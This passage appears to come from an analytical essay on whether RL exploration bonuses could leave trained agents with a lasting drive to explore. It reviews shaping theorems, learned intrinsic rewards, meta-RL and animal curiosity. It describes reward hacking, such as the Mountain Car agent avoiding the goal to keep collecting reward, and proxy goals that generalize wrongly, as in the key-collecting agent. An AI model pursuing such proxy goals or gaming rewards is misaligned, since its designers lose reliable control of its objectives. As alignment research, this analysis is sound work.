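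A demonstration would be quicker still, because the agent could reach the reward by copying one recording of the 20 right actions. An agent pretrained on text might already know the sequence if somebody had written it down. Many copies of an agent could also compensate for a poor exploration method by pooling their experience, at least on a chain this short.

In most of these cases, somebody else has done the exploring or already knew the answer. Whoever recorded the demonstration had to find a solution first, and a designer who rewards every right step has to be able to recognise one. The agent can skip exploration only on problems that people already know how to solve. This limit matters most for very capable agents, since people will want them to discover things that nobody knows yet.

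A designer can also get exploration by changing what counts as success. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, score a policy by the best of several tries instead of by its average result. One of their examples has two levers, of which one pays 1 and the other nothing, with a 75 per cent chance that the right-hand lever is the one that pays. With a single try, the agent should always pull the right-hand lever. With two tries, and credit only for the better one, it gains nothing by pulling the same lever twice. If it pulls the right-hand lever with probability p on each try, its expected score is

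0.75 × (1 − (1 − p)²) + 0.25 × (1 − p²)

The score is highest when p is 0.75, at about 0.81, compared with 0.75 for an agent that never varies its choice. With five tries, the best p falls to about 0.57. The agent explores because exploring raises its score, which includes no reward for novelty. Once the paying lever is known, the best policy is to pull it every time, so the exploration stops.

In a video game, an agent can't usually go back and try the same moment again, so Nishimori and colleagues used the agent's value estimates to judge how other actions would have turned out. Their method builds on a standard algorithm. On four simplified Atari games, it did better than versions of that algorithm with a bonus for novelty or for varied actions. On Craftax, an open-ended game that requires long-range planning, it earned 11.87 per cent of the maximum reward, compared with 11.85 per cent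 for the best version with a bonus and 9.31 per cent for the standard algorithm without one.

Nishimori and colleagues caution that the exploration in these games looked more like extra randomness in the choice of actions than a coherent search for information. Extra randomness is of little use on the chain. Their results are good evidence that a bonus is unnecessary where varied behaviour is enough, but weaker evidence about problems that need a long, directed search. Scoring the best of several tries could also count as an exploration heuristic in the broad sense that premise 1 allows. But it contains no reward for novelty that a trained agent might come to value, and other experiments have produced exploration with a purely greedy objective.

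Nishimori and colleagues cite several papers from 2025 and 2026 in which language models are trained on reasoning problems with pass@K, an objective that gives credit if at least one of K attempts is right. It gives no extra reward for trying an unfamiliar approach. This works only if some attempts succeed, which a pretrained model can often manage because it starts with plausible ideas about what to try. It is less clear that this would be enough for long tasks in which even plausible attempts almost never succeed.

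A weaker version of premise 1 still holds, which is that a learner in a hard world needs some source of exploratory experience. That source may be a reward for exploring, a fixed rule, a training objective or other people's discoveries, and it need not be inside the agent. The bird with the poor memory is the best case for a stronger version, since its limitation was permanent and a lasting reward for exploring was the best reward the search found. But Sorg and colleagues chose that reward and built it in, whereas premise 2 requires training to produce something similar inside an agent without anyone intending it.

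## How a training heuristic could end up inside the agent

Premise 2 is that an exploration heuristic in the training code tends to produce something similar inside the agent. How likely this is depends on where the heuristic operates during training and on whether the agent could still gain anything by exploring after learning the task.

### Where a heuristic can sit

| Place | Example | After training |
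|---|---|---|
| Rule for collecting experience | ε-greedy random moves | Goes, unless the designer leaves it running |
| Reward used in training | Count bonus | Goes, though the agent has learned from it |
| Reward that stays on in use | Recency reward of the worm-eating bird | Stays, because the designer keeps it |
| Learned value function | Estimates that include expected bonuses | Stays if the agent uses the estimates to choose actions |
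| Policy | Learned habit of trying each lever once | Stays |
| Goal represented inside the policy | Finding out whatever is unknown | Stays, and can guide the agent in new situations |

Random moves are the easiest to remove, since the designer only has to set their probability, ε, to zero. They affect what the agent becomes by changing the experience it learns from, but an agent that finds a good route through random moves can keep using it without making more of them. Some algorithms instead train a policy that gives each action a probability. The randomness is then part of the policy, and it lasts until the designer makes the agent always take the most likely action.

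An exploration reward that stays on while the agent is in use can shape its behavior without any special mechanism. This matters for agents that keep learning after release and for agents that plan by adding up predicted rewards, as Sorg's bird did. If one of these agents seeks novelty, that is because somebody decided it should, and that person can change the reward.

A training heuristic could also end up, less obviously, in the value function. In the two-lever example with the count bonus, lever A's total briefly exceeds B's after 26 pulls of B. If the designer stops training at this moment and has the agent act on the stored totals, it will pull A for ever, earning 0.4 less each time than it would from B. The exploration bonus still affects the agent after training, but as a fixed preference for the lever that happened to be less familiar when training stopped, rather than as curiosity.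 If the agent went on learning from the payoffs alone, its estimate for A would fall back towards A's real payoff of 0.6.

Training with a novelty bonus can also give a policy a fixed preference instead of a preference for novelty. Whether something is novel depends on what the agent has already seen, so a network can seek novelty only if it has a memory or some other sign of what is familiar. A network that sees only the current screen can't distinguish its first visit to a room from its hundredth. Training could instead make it prefer the kinds of thing that used to earn the bonus, such as unopened doors. Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for agents with memory, like the networks that Lange and Sprekeler trained.

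### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

In 1999 the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which added rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Other added rewards can change it, as with the cyclist that rode in circles. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to four positions in a row. Each move between them gives a reward of -1, and the final move to the goal gives 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back still gives -1, so the cyclist gains 1 every time it goes forward and back. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, it earns more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

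The cure is to charge the cyclist for going back. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward when action a takes the agent from s to s′:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. In Klassen's example γ is 1 and the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still adds 3 to the reward, but a move back now subtracts 3. Going forward and back therefore gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

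The theorem states that if the added reward has this form, the policies that earn the most with it are the same ones that earn the most without it. The reason is that the additions cancel. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential after Φ(s₀) is added once and subtracted once with the same weight, so the sum is −Φ(s₀) whatever route the agent takes. Since every policy gets the same addition from a given starting point, the ranking of the policies doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, conversely, any added reward of another form will change which policy is best in at least some environment.

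In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved Singh and colleagues' claim that such shaping rewards act like different initial value estimates. The proof compares a learner that receives the shaping reward F with one that never does, but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimate for every action in state s. Given the same experience, the two learners change their estimates by the same amount at every step. Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions also make both learners behave the same way.

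An agent's initial estimates of reward can serve as an exploration heuristic. An agent that expects high reward from places it has never visited will go and look at them. Wiewiora notes that in deterministic environments, an optimistic learner finds a goal in time that grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. A learner that starts with estimates that are too low may need exponential time, as the random agent did on the chain of twenty states.

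The theorem describes only the best policy, and an agent may stop training before it reaches that policy. It may then still overestimate the value of states it seldom visited and be drawn to them, which is again a fixed preference for certain states.

### Bonuses for agents that learn as they act

A potential that depends only on the current state can't reward novelty, because a place is novel only relative to where the agent has been. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extended the theorem to potentials that depend on everything the agent has experienced so far. If h is the agent's history before a step and h′ its history afterwards, the added reward is

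γφ(h′) − φ(h)

For instance, the potential φ could be the number of different states the agent has visited. The paper treats learning as a Bayes-adaptive decision process, in which a "policy" is a complete way of learning, including how much to explore. The additions cancel as before, so the bonus doesn't change which way of learning is best. Lidayan and colleagues proved that no other form of bonus can guarantee this.

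They tested the result with meta-reinforcement learning. A network played games of ten pulls on two levers, one of which paid out 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and had to work out which was which in each game. An outer algorithm adjusted the network to improve its scores. Without further help, this process first produced networks that switched levers too often and only gradually learned to settle on one. To speed this up, the experimenters rewarded pulls of the lever that had paid out first in that game. When they put this reward in the potential form, the networks learned to settle sooner and still reached the best strategy.

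When they added the same reward directly, the trained networks stuck too closely to the first lever that paid. In one game in twenty, the network pulls the poor lever first and it pays. A network that then stays with that lever can expect 0.9 payouts from the remaining nine pulls, compared with 8.1 from the other lever.

This supports premise 2 quite directly. Only the outer algorithm used the added reward, and the networks never received it as an input. Yet the networks themselves acquired the preference, and deleting the reward from the code after training would not remove that preference from their weights. The preference here was against exploring, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that. A direct reward for switching levers could presumably have produced networks that switch too much. The experiment also shows that a designer can get the faster learning without the lasting preference.

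Most training produces a policy for one environment rather than a way of learning. For this case, Lidayan and colleagues also require that the potential never falls and has an upper limit. At some point in training, the potential can then rise almost no further, so the bonus can make almost no difference to which policy is best. In one of their examples, only one of 100 levers gives a reward, and the potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. With this bonus, the agent tried more levers than an ε-greedy agent did, and it still ended up pulling the rewarding lever every time.

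The experimenters gave another agent a bonus for variety in its last ten pulls. It kept switching between the paying lever and the others, which earned it more reward in total but less from the task. The difference is that an agent can earn a variety bonus repeatedly, as it can the recency reward, but can try each lever for the first time only once.

The same problem occurred in a standard test called Mountain Car, where a car in a valley has to climb one slope to build up enough speed for the other. The car loses one point for every step until it reaches the flag at the top. Lidayan and colleagues first rewarded the car for its distance from the bottom of the valley. It learned to climb higher, but then avoided the flag so it could keep collecting the reward. When they used the greatest distance reached so far as a potential, the car learned to reach the flag sooner than it did without help.

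A designer may have good reason not to insist on such a guarantee. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) argue in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* that a limited agent, like the bird with the poor memory, may do better with a reward that changes which policy is best. If such limits are as common as premise 1 suggests, designers will sometimes prefer bonuses that the theorems don't cover.

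### When a bonus changes what the agent learns

The exploration bonus is usually added to the task reward. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) point out in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* that the policy that earns the most from this sum may be worse at the task than a policy trained on the task reward alone. They illustrate this with a small world in which the agent earns 1 for each step it spends at a certain spot at the top of the map. A corridor along the bottom contains dots that move to new random positions at the start of every episode. The bonus is random network distillation (RND), a widely used reward for visiting unfamiliar states. Because the dots keep moving, the corridor keeps yielding bonuses throughout training. Over five runs, agents with the bonus earned less task reward on average than agents without it.

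Results on Atari games were more mixed. Chen and colleagues trained agents on 61 games, at least five times per game for each method, and compared the game scores at the end of training. An agent with the RND bonus had a 0.49 probability of outscoring one without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52), so the bonus was no improvement overall. But it had large effects in both directions in individual games, helping a great deal in *Montezuma's Revenge* and doing harm in *James Bond*. The experimenters also tried different sizes of bonus in a smaller set of games, and no size worked well in all of them.

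Their own method adjusts the balance during training. It trains one policy on the task reward alone and another on the task reward plus the bonus, and gives the task reward more weight whenever the second policy does worse at the task than the first. This raised the probability of outscoring an agent without a bonus to 0.65. The weight on the task reward grew during training in most games but shrank in some. In *Carnival*, the agent's score jumped late in training as the bonus came to count for more.

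These scores are only indirect evidence for premise 2. An agent that had learned to neglect the task in favor of novelty would score badly, but so would one that the bonus had only kept from finding the task reward. An agent that scores well may also have learned to seek novelty, since doing so may barely lower its score in a particular game.

One method in the comparison is more relevant to what remains after a bonus is gone. It starts with the RND bonus and steadily reduces it during training. These agents did better than agents with a constant bonus, which suggests that the constant bonus had lowered the task reward some of them earned. But Chen and colleagues report only game scores for this method, which don't measure whether agents that once had the bonus still go out of their way to look at unfamiliar things.

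To find that out, an experimenter could combine two of the earlier tests for a drive. The experimenter would train some agents with a bonus and others without until both groups did the task equally well, then remove the bonus and place new but useless objects slightly off the agents' usual route. If the agents trained with the bonus made more detours to inspect the objects, the bonus would have had a lasting effect. Using different kinds of object would show whether those agents were drawn to novelty in general or to whatever had earned the bonus.

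### How a means can become an end

Even without a bonus, an agent trained on the task reward might come to explore for its own sake if exploring regularly leads to that reward. The shaping theorems don't rule this out, because they concern which behaviour earns the most reward. Two networks can have different goals but behave identically in training, then act differently in a new setting.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) gives three conditions for a network to have goals. The network must represent outcomes, meaning features of its surroundings that it could influence. It must represent predictions about which courses of action would lead to which outcomes. And it must consistently use these representations to choose actions that it predicts will bring about some favoured set of outcomes, which are its goals. Alignment researchers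 often call a policy that plans in this way a mesa-optimiser. If it has adopted a goal only because that goal correlated with reward in training, they call it a proxy goal.

A 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, summarised by Ngo and colleagues, shows how a means can take the place of an end. The agent earned reward for opening boxes, and each box used up one key. In training there were always more boxes than keys. With ten boxes and five keys, for example, the agent can use every key it finds, so an agent that seeks keys does just as well as one that seeks open boxes. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agent competently went on collecting keys although it could no longer use most of them.

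This is close to what premise 2 needs, with keys in place of information. The agent had received no bonus for keys, and it kept collecting them after they stopped being useful. It is less clear whether the agent had a goal in Ngo and colleagues' sense, since it may have learned only to walk towards keys, without predicting the result.

Ngo and colleagues say it is an open question how far existing networks plan towards goals of their own, but they cite some evidence that networks have the necessary parts. A network that learned to play Capture the Flag had individual neurons that responded to events such as the theft of its team's flag. In simpler settings, other networks learned to plan without anyone programming them to, and could solve harder problems than those they had trained on.

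Ngo and colleagues expect that, other things being equal, training will favour the goals that go along with reward most consistently. For example, many real tasks require an agent to acquire resources, so training could reinforce that goal across all of them. The same reasoning applies to information, which an agent has to gather in most tasks of any difficulty. Ngo and colleagues also suggest that training may favour goals with fewer conditions, because a network can represent those more simply. If so, "find out what is unknown" might have an advantage over "find out what is unknown as long as it is worth the trouble". These are arguments about what training is likely to do, and Ngo and colleagues present their paper mainly as conceptual analysis of existing findings.

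Greater ability wouldn't necessarily correct such a goal. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts what its actions will do and one that predicts how much reward will follow. If the reward model is biased, improving the first model only makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong thing. Training the reward model on task reward plus a novelty bonus would introduce this kind of bias. Deleting the bonus from the training code later would leave the bias in the trained model.

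However, the analogy with keys is weakened because exploring usually stops being useful during training, once the agent has learned where the reward is. As long as boxes outnumbered keys, every key was useful, so training gave the agent no reason to leave one behind. An agent that keeps exploring after it has learned where the reward is loses task reward, so training discourages the habit. Lange and Sprekeler's networks could learn when not to explore because their training included games where exploring wasn't worthwhile. Ngo and colleagues similarly expect a wider range of training tasks to remove many, though perhaps not all, accidental links between reward and other things.

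This correction is weak when exploring too much barely reduces the agent's reward. It is also weak when useful information never runs out. For example, an agent trained on long research projects might earn reward for finding things out throughout each project. A drive to explore and a strategy of exploring would then lead to different actions in few training situations, so the reward could not select one over the other.

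## Experiments in which exploration was learned rather than programmed

General arguments do not settle whether training is more likely to leave an agent with a drive to explore or only a strategy of exploring. Some experiments provide more direct evidence because the experimenters did not decide in advance how the agent should explore. They used an outer process, such as a search or a second layer of learning, to keep whatever earned the most task reward, and then observed how the resulting agents behaved.

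The outer process can adjust either the agent's reward or its policy. If it adjusts the reward, the agent values whatever that reward favours for its own sake, so the most important question is whether the reward for exploring ever stops. If it adjusts the policy, researchers have to judge from the agent's behaviour whether it has a drive.

### Rewards found by search

In the experiment with boxes, Singh and colleagues used their search for the best reward function as a stand-in for evolution. Each agent still had to learn where the boxes were. The boxes stood in two of the four corners of a 6 × 6 grid divided by barriers, and the corners differed from one life to the next. A box stayed half open for one step after the agent opened it. The agent could eat during that step, and then the food escaped. At each step, an open box had a 10 per cent chance of closing, which restored its food.

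The reward functions could depend only on whether the agent had just eaten and on the state of the two boxes. Singh and colleagues ran the search for two kinds of life, one of 10,000 steps with food throughout and one of 20,000 steps with food only in the second half. These are the best reward functions they found:

| Situation | Food throughout | Food only in second half |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
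| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

In the lives with food only in the second half, opening a box was worth 0.04 more to the agent than any other hungry step, while eating was worth at least 0.35 more. Agents with the best reward function ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. Agents with the best reward function based only on eating mostly waited beside one box until it closed. This took ten steps on average, longer than the average trip to the other box. Under some other reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

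The reward for opening boxes never declines, since it doesn't depend on what the agent has done or learned before. The agent therefore values opening boxes for its own sake. But this is a preference for one kind of event, and it would be just as strong in an agent that knew everything about the boxes. The search couldn't have found a preference for novelty, because none of the reward functions it tested depended on what the agent had already seen. The agents also never had to give up food to open boxes, since they had to open a box to eat and there was no food for half their lives. A third box that never held food would have been a better test of their preference.

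Agents rewarded only for eating also explored, but for a different reason. The best reward of this kind included a small penalty for each step spent hungry, which made the agent's initial estimates of about zero too optimistic. This exploration wears off as experience corrects those estimates.

The second experiment used the worm-eating bird with the poor memory, and the search found the weights already described, 0.989 for recency and 0.147 for eating. The bird's exploration comes closer to a lasting drive than any other in these experiments, because its bonus depends only on how long it has neglected an action. If a new worm appeared in front of it after every meal, it would still leave to explore the corridors, since eating on the spot would earn about 0.147 per step and a long-neglected action earns almost 0.989. In the world used to select this reward, however, exploring was never useless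 for long, because a new worm appeared in an unknown place after each meal.

Testing reward functions one by one soon becomes impractical. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) instead adjusted the reward gradually during the agent's life. Later researchers applied similar methods to rewards computed by neural networks.

### A reward that stops when the goal is found

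In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) used a neural network with memory to calculate the agent's reward. The network receives every observation, action and reward in the agent's life so far, which may cover hundreds of episodes. The agent learns only from the network's output, not directly from the task reward. The agent starts each new life with a random policy, so only the reward network carries over from one life to the next.

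An outer algorithm trains this network over many lives. It calculates how a small change to the network would have altered the agent's policy, and how that would have changed the task reward earned over the rest of the life. It then changes the network in the direction that would have increased that reward. Tracing the effect through thousands of policy updates would take too much computation, so the algorithm traces it through a few and estimates the rest with a value function.

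In a task called Empty Rooms, the agent had to find an invisible goal. The goal stayed in one place for a life of 200 episodes, then moved for the next life. Until the agent found it, the trained network rewarded visits to new places. Afterwards it rewarded returning to the goal and stopped rewarding exploration. Zheng and colleagues explain that the network had learned from earlier lives that there is only one goal. Agents learned the task faster with this reward than with the task reward alone or with a count bonus.

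The experimenters also tried two designed bonuses, the count bonus and one for prediction error. Both tended to make agents search the rooms, but made it harder for them to use the goal once they had found it. The count bonus fades separately for each place, so places the agent has seldom visited can keep distracting it after it has found the goal.

Another task, Random ABC, is a better test for a drive because it includes something unknown that isn't worth finding out. Three objects give rewards that are fixed within a life but differ between lives. A's reward is between −1 and 1, B's is between −0.5 and 0, and C's is between 0 and 0.5. Since B can never be better than C, learning exactly how bad B is has no value. The trained network rewarded the agent for trying A and C in the first few episodes and then for returning to the better of the two. It gave a negative reward for going to B throughout.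 A bonus for novelty would have favoured at least one visit to B.

Nishimori and colleagues found similar selectivity when they scored a policy by the best of several tries. In one of their examples, one lever always pays 2 and another pays an unknown amount, expected to be 1 on average. If the second lever can't pay more than 2, the best policy never tries it. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it pays 10 and it otherwise pays nothing, their formula implies that with two tries the best policy picks it about 31 per cent of the time.

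Zheng and colleagues' reward could also restart exploration. In a third task, A was worth 1 and C −1, or the reverse, and the values swapped every 250 episodes. The network had learned from earlier lives when a swap was due, and a few episodes beforehand it began to give negative rewards for what had been the agent's best choice. The agent's choices became more random, although nothing new had appeared to attract it, and it adapted quickly when the swap came.

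These results depended on memory. Agents did worse when the experimenters let the network see only the current step, because it then had no record of which places the agent had visited or what an object was worth in an earlier episode. In most of the tasks, agents also benefited from an outer algorithm that counted reward over their whole life. Trying object A may end an episode with a loss, so an algorithm that scored each episode separately would have discouraged it.

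The agent kept only the changes to its policy from one episode to the next, and it went to unvisited places because it earned reward there. The strategy was mostly in the reward network, which rewarded exploration only while it was useful. A drive can therefore be nearly as selective as a strategy if the reward that produces it depends on enough of the agent's history.

This selectivity may not persist in a different environment. The trained network still worked for agents with reversed controls and for agents with another learning algorithm, so one learned reward can make many kinds of agent explore. But every life in Empty Rooms had exactly one goal, and if there were a second, better one, the network would probably stop rewarding exploration too soon. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports that a reward found by search gave no protection against a reset action that the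 search had not included, and learning fell below that of agents trained on the task reward alone.

### Exploration from a greedy objective

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained an agent's policy without adding a reward for exploring. The agent was a three-billion-parameter language model, retrained to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions and rewards. In one test, it chose among three levers that gave rewards with fixed but unknown probabilities. New levers replaced them after 30 episodes on average.

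On a scale where random choice scores 0 and always choosing the best lever scores 1, the agent scored 0.704, compared with 0.614 for Thompson sampling, a standard method, and 0.499 for an ε-greedy agent. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payoff for each lever from its current beliefs and pulls the lever with the highest draw. As the beliefs become more certain, the draws vary less and the method gradually stops exploring. Rentschler and Roberts point out that Thompson sampling is designed for good long-run results, so another method can beat it in a short game.

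The agent's score fell to 0.509 when the levers lasted ten episodes on average, to 0.325 when they lasted three, and to 0.043 when they changed after every episode. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration emerges only if tasks repeat. The last score is weak evidence for this, because no agent can beat chance on levers it will never see again, however much it explores. Thompson sampling and ε-greedy also scored about zero when the levers changed after every episode.

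Memory had a less regular effect. The agent scored 0.792 with room for 256 tokens, the units in which a language model reads its input, and 0.704 with room for 1,024. It scored 0.547 with 64 tokens and did no better than chance with 32. These figures, too, measure reward, so a low score could mean that the agent stopped exploring or that it explored and then forgot what it found.

Rentschler and Roberts also ran the agent many times with the same three levers and found that its choices differed a great deal between runs at first, then became more uniform as evidence accumulated. The agent can't have been exploring strategically in this test, though the pattern resembles a strategy that switches off. They had trained it to maximize only the reward of the current episode, so it had no reason to give up reward for information it could use later. It did about as well on the levers as the agent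 trained to look further ahead.

They suggest, though they say there is no theoretical proof, that the model's value estimates vary with the details of its record, as if it were drawing from a range of plausible payoffs. This would come close to Thompson sampling. Some of the early variety may also come from the different record of random play that began each run. Under either explanation, the agent explores less as evidence accumulates, even though it doesn't plan to use the information and has no taste for novelty.

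Planning ahead mattered more in a small grid where the agent had to reach a goal without falling into holes. The agent scored 0.670 when trained to count reward from later episodes and 0.408 when trained to count only reward from the current episode. Rentschler and Roberts report that it visited many squares early on and later concentrated on routes to the goal. This pattern is less clear in their counts for one grid, where the agent spent 85 per cent of its early steps and 73 per cent of its late steps on two squares. It did learn to avoid the holes. In some runs it found the goal early by chance and stopped exploring, and in others it never found the goal.

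The agent didn't have to explore to learn any of this. Its training data came from actions chosen uniformly at random, and the experimenters also filled its memory with random play before each test. The experiment therefore supports the weaker version of premise 1, that a learner needs exploratory experience from somewhere. Random play supplies enough with three levers or a small grid. On the chain of twenty states, it would almost never have reached the reward, so an agent trained on the greedy objective would have had almost no rewards to learn from.

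### Comparing trained agents with the ideal learner

In a few simple problems, researchers can compare a trained agent with the ideal learner, which plans through all the beliefs it might come to hold. When there are two levers that each either give a reward or don't, this learner only has to remember how often each has succeeded and failed. If a lever's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 before any pulls, a lever that has succeeded five times in nine pulls has a 6/11 chance, or about 0.545, of succeeding on the next, while an untried lever has a 0.5 chance. With one pull left, the ideal learner chooses the familiar lever. With two left, it tries the new lever first and goes back to the familiar one if the new one fails, which earns 1.106 rewards on average, compared with 1.091 for starting with the familiar lever.

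*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) used meta-reinforcement learning to train networks with memory on two-lever games of 20 pulls. The games' payoffs were the only training reward. The trained networks earned almost the same payoff as the ideal learner. Networks from separate training runs differed early on but converged to the same behaviour.

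Mikulik and colleagues also compared what the two kinds of agent remembered. When they converted a trained network's memory into the ideal learner's record, it produced nearly the same choices. Converting in the other direction was less accurate. They suspect that the networks retained details the ideal learner ignores, such as the order of wins and losses.

Since the ideal learner has no drive to explore, this is good evidence that training can produce a strategy without one. But in the lever games, Mikulik and colleagues compared behaviour by the reward it earned. A network that preferred the less familiar of two equally good levers would have earned just as much, so the comparison would have missed that preference. They also chose problems whose ideal solution they could calculate, and networks large enough to represent it. The counter-reply concerns the suboptimal agents that training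 may produce in more complex tasks. Mikulik and colleagues warn that training may not reach the ideal in such tasks, and say further work is needed to find out what kind of agents it then produces.

Later studies give some idea of how agents fall short. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) found that ordinary memory agents came close to the ideal return on tasks with two levers. In the hardest version of a task with unreliable observations, only agents with added prediction modules came close. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes a bias towards exploitation in language models trained on lever problems, the opposite of what a drive to explore would cause.

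Training can also give an agent an attitude to the unknown itself. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that the ideal learner is neutral about ambiguity: it acts in a new situation as if it knew the odds, whereas people tend to avoid such situations. A modified form of meta-training produced agents that behaved differently when they recognised that they lacked knowledge. So memory agents' neutrality comes from the usual training objective, and another objective could give them a liking for the unknown or an aversion to it.

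### Curiosity as an adjustable setting

Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single policy to act both with and without curiosity. They designed the curiosity reward themselves. It favours unfamiliar observations and errors in predicting the surroundings, and it fades over several episodes of the same task. The policy also takes as input two numbers that set the weights of curiosity, the task reward and other possible goals. The training program varies both numbers, so the policy learns to behave appropriately for each combination.

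The experimenters tried the policy on simulated tasks with a robot arm. The gripper kept reaching new parts of the table in each episode when they set the policy to explore, but largely repeated its first attempt when they set it to follow the task reward. The same network had learned both behaviours, so training with a curiosity reward doesn't have to produce an agent that always explores.

The network in this result could tell from its inputs whether curiosity was rewarded. A policy trained on a fixed sum of task reward and bonus has no such input, so the designer can't turn its curiosity down in this way after training. Grigsby and colleagues measured how much of the table the gripper covered, but didn't test whether the policy, when set to follow the task, would detour to inspect something new and useless. The network also keeps its capacity to explore after training, and anyone who controls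 the inputs can make it explore.

### Memory and the end of exploration

In these experiments, agents with memory generally learned to explore less once they had the information they needed, while the best reward for the bird with the poor memory kept it exploring all its life. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that the memory doesn't have to be in the agent's policy, since it was enough for the reward network to detect whether the agent had found the goal.

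The pattern is inferred from experiments with grids and levers that also differ in other ways. The bird's worm kept moving, while the invisible goal stayed in place for the agent's whole life. Even with a perfect memory, the bird would have to search again after each meal, but only in the corridors where the worm could still be.

A direct test would be to give the bird a better memory and repeat the search for its best reward. If memory makes the difference, the reward found should put much less weight on recency once the bird can remember which corridors it has checked since its last meal. It is harder to judge whether a capable agent in the real world would be more like the bird or the agents with levers, since it would remember far more than the bird but also have far more to keep track of.

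## Human curiosity as the evolutionary precedent

People remember far more than the bird with the poor memory and plan much further ahead, yet they still seem to value finding things out for its own sake. In the counter-reply, they serve as a precedent for trained agents. Natural selection favoured ancestors who explored, because exploring helped them find food, avoid danger and raise children. It could in principle have produced people who explore only when they expect the knowledge to help them leave more descendants, but people also read about things like black holes. If training also keeps whatever gets good results, it might leave an artificial agent with a similar liking for knowledge, whatever its task.

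Human curiosity supports this argument only if it is a drive and persists in competent adults, and if training resembles evolution in the relevant ways. The comparison between training and evolution is the most problematic of these conditions.

### Curiosity as a primary reward

An influential theory by the psychologist Clark Hull traced all motivation to a few bodily needs. On this theory, animals act to reduce primary drives such as hunger, thirst and pain. Reducing one of these drives is a primary reward, which works without learning. Anything that regularly comes before a primary reward, as the metronome came before meat for Pavlov's dogs, becomes a secondary reward. An animal would therefore explore because exploring has led to food or safety in the past.

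Singh and colleagues compare an artificial learner's reward function to primary reward and its learned value function to secondary reward. If curiosity were a secondary reward, it would be an estimate that further experience could correct, and an animal would lose interest in exploring once it stopped being useful. That would fit the view that trained agents' exploratory drives fade.

In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported an experiment that was hard to fit into this theory. He gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle that opened only if they moved six catches, clasps and levers in the right order. They could see from the start that it held no food. According to Nagel, they worked at it avidly until they could open it reliably, and their progress looked just like that of hungry or thirsty animals learning a task. Harlow concluded that monkeys have a drive to manipulate things.

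Rats explore even when they have an obvious reason to do something else. Nagel describes a 1925 report on rats that had gone 24 hours without food. When they returned to their cages, they explored the fresh bedding before touching the openly available food. Other rats, as mentioned earlier, crossed an electrified floor to reach unfamiliar places.

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne called curiosity's independent force "rather embarrassing" for theories like Hull's. He also pointed out that exploration appears too early in life for animals to have learned it from hunger or pain. Singh and colleagues make the same point about children, who start exploring too soon after birth to have had much chance to associate it with being fed.

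A secondary reward undergoes extinction, meaning it loses its power to reinforce behavior, unless the primary reward often follows it. Singh and colleagues report that the opportunity to explore keeps this power without any such pairing, which supports their view that curiosity evolved as a primary reward.

Animals will learn something new in order to explore. Monkeys learn to press a bar for a chance to look out of a window, and experimenters can use a chance to explore as the reward for learning other tasks. A stubborn habit of wandering about might survive without a food reward, but it wouldn't explain why a monkey learns to press a bar.

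The benefits of exploring may also come too late for an animal to learn from them. Nagel describes a 1988 experiment that compared rats raised in plain cages with rats raised among wooden toys, sections of tunnel and metal enclosures. The experimenter put each rat in an arena and chased it with a noisy remote-controlled car. The only way out was through a box that opened at the top. All the rats explored the arena, but only those raised with objects to explore escaped within three minutes. A young rat climbing over a toy cannot learn that this will one day help it escape, so such practice could evolve only if rats found it rewarding at the time.

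### What people will risk for an answer

People will put up with pain to find out something trivial. Nagel describes an experiment by Hsee and Ruan (2016) in which participants waited alone for four minutes with 30 trick pens. Pens with a red sticker always gave a mildly painful shock when clicked, pens with a green sticker never did, and pens with a yellow sticker might do either. On average, participants clicked 4.2 yellow pens, 1.7 green ones and 1.0 red one, although they could have passed the time without risking a shock by clicking only green pens.

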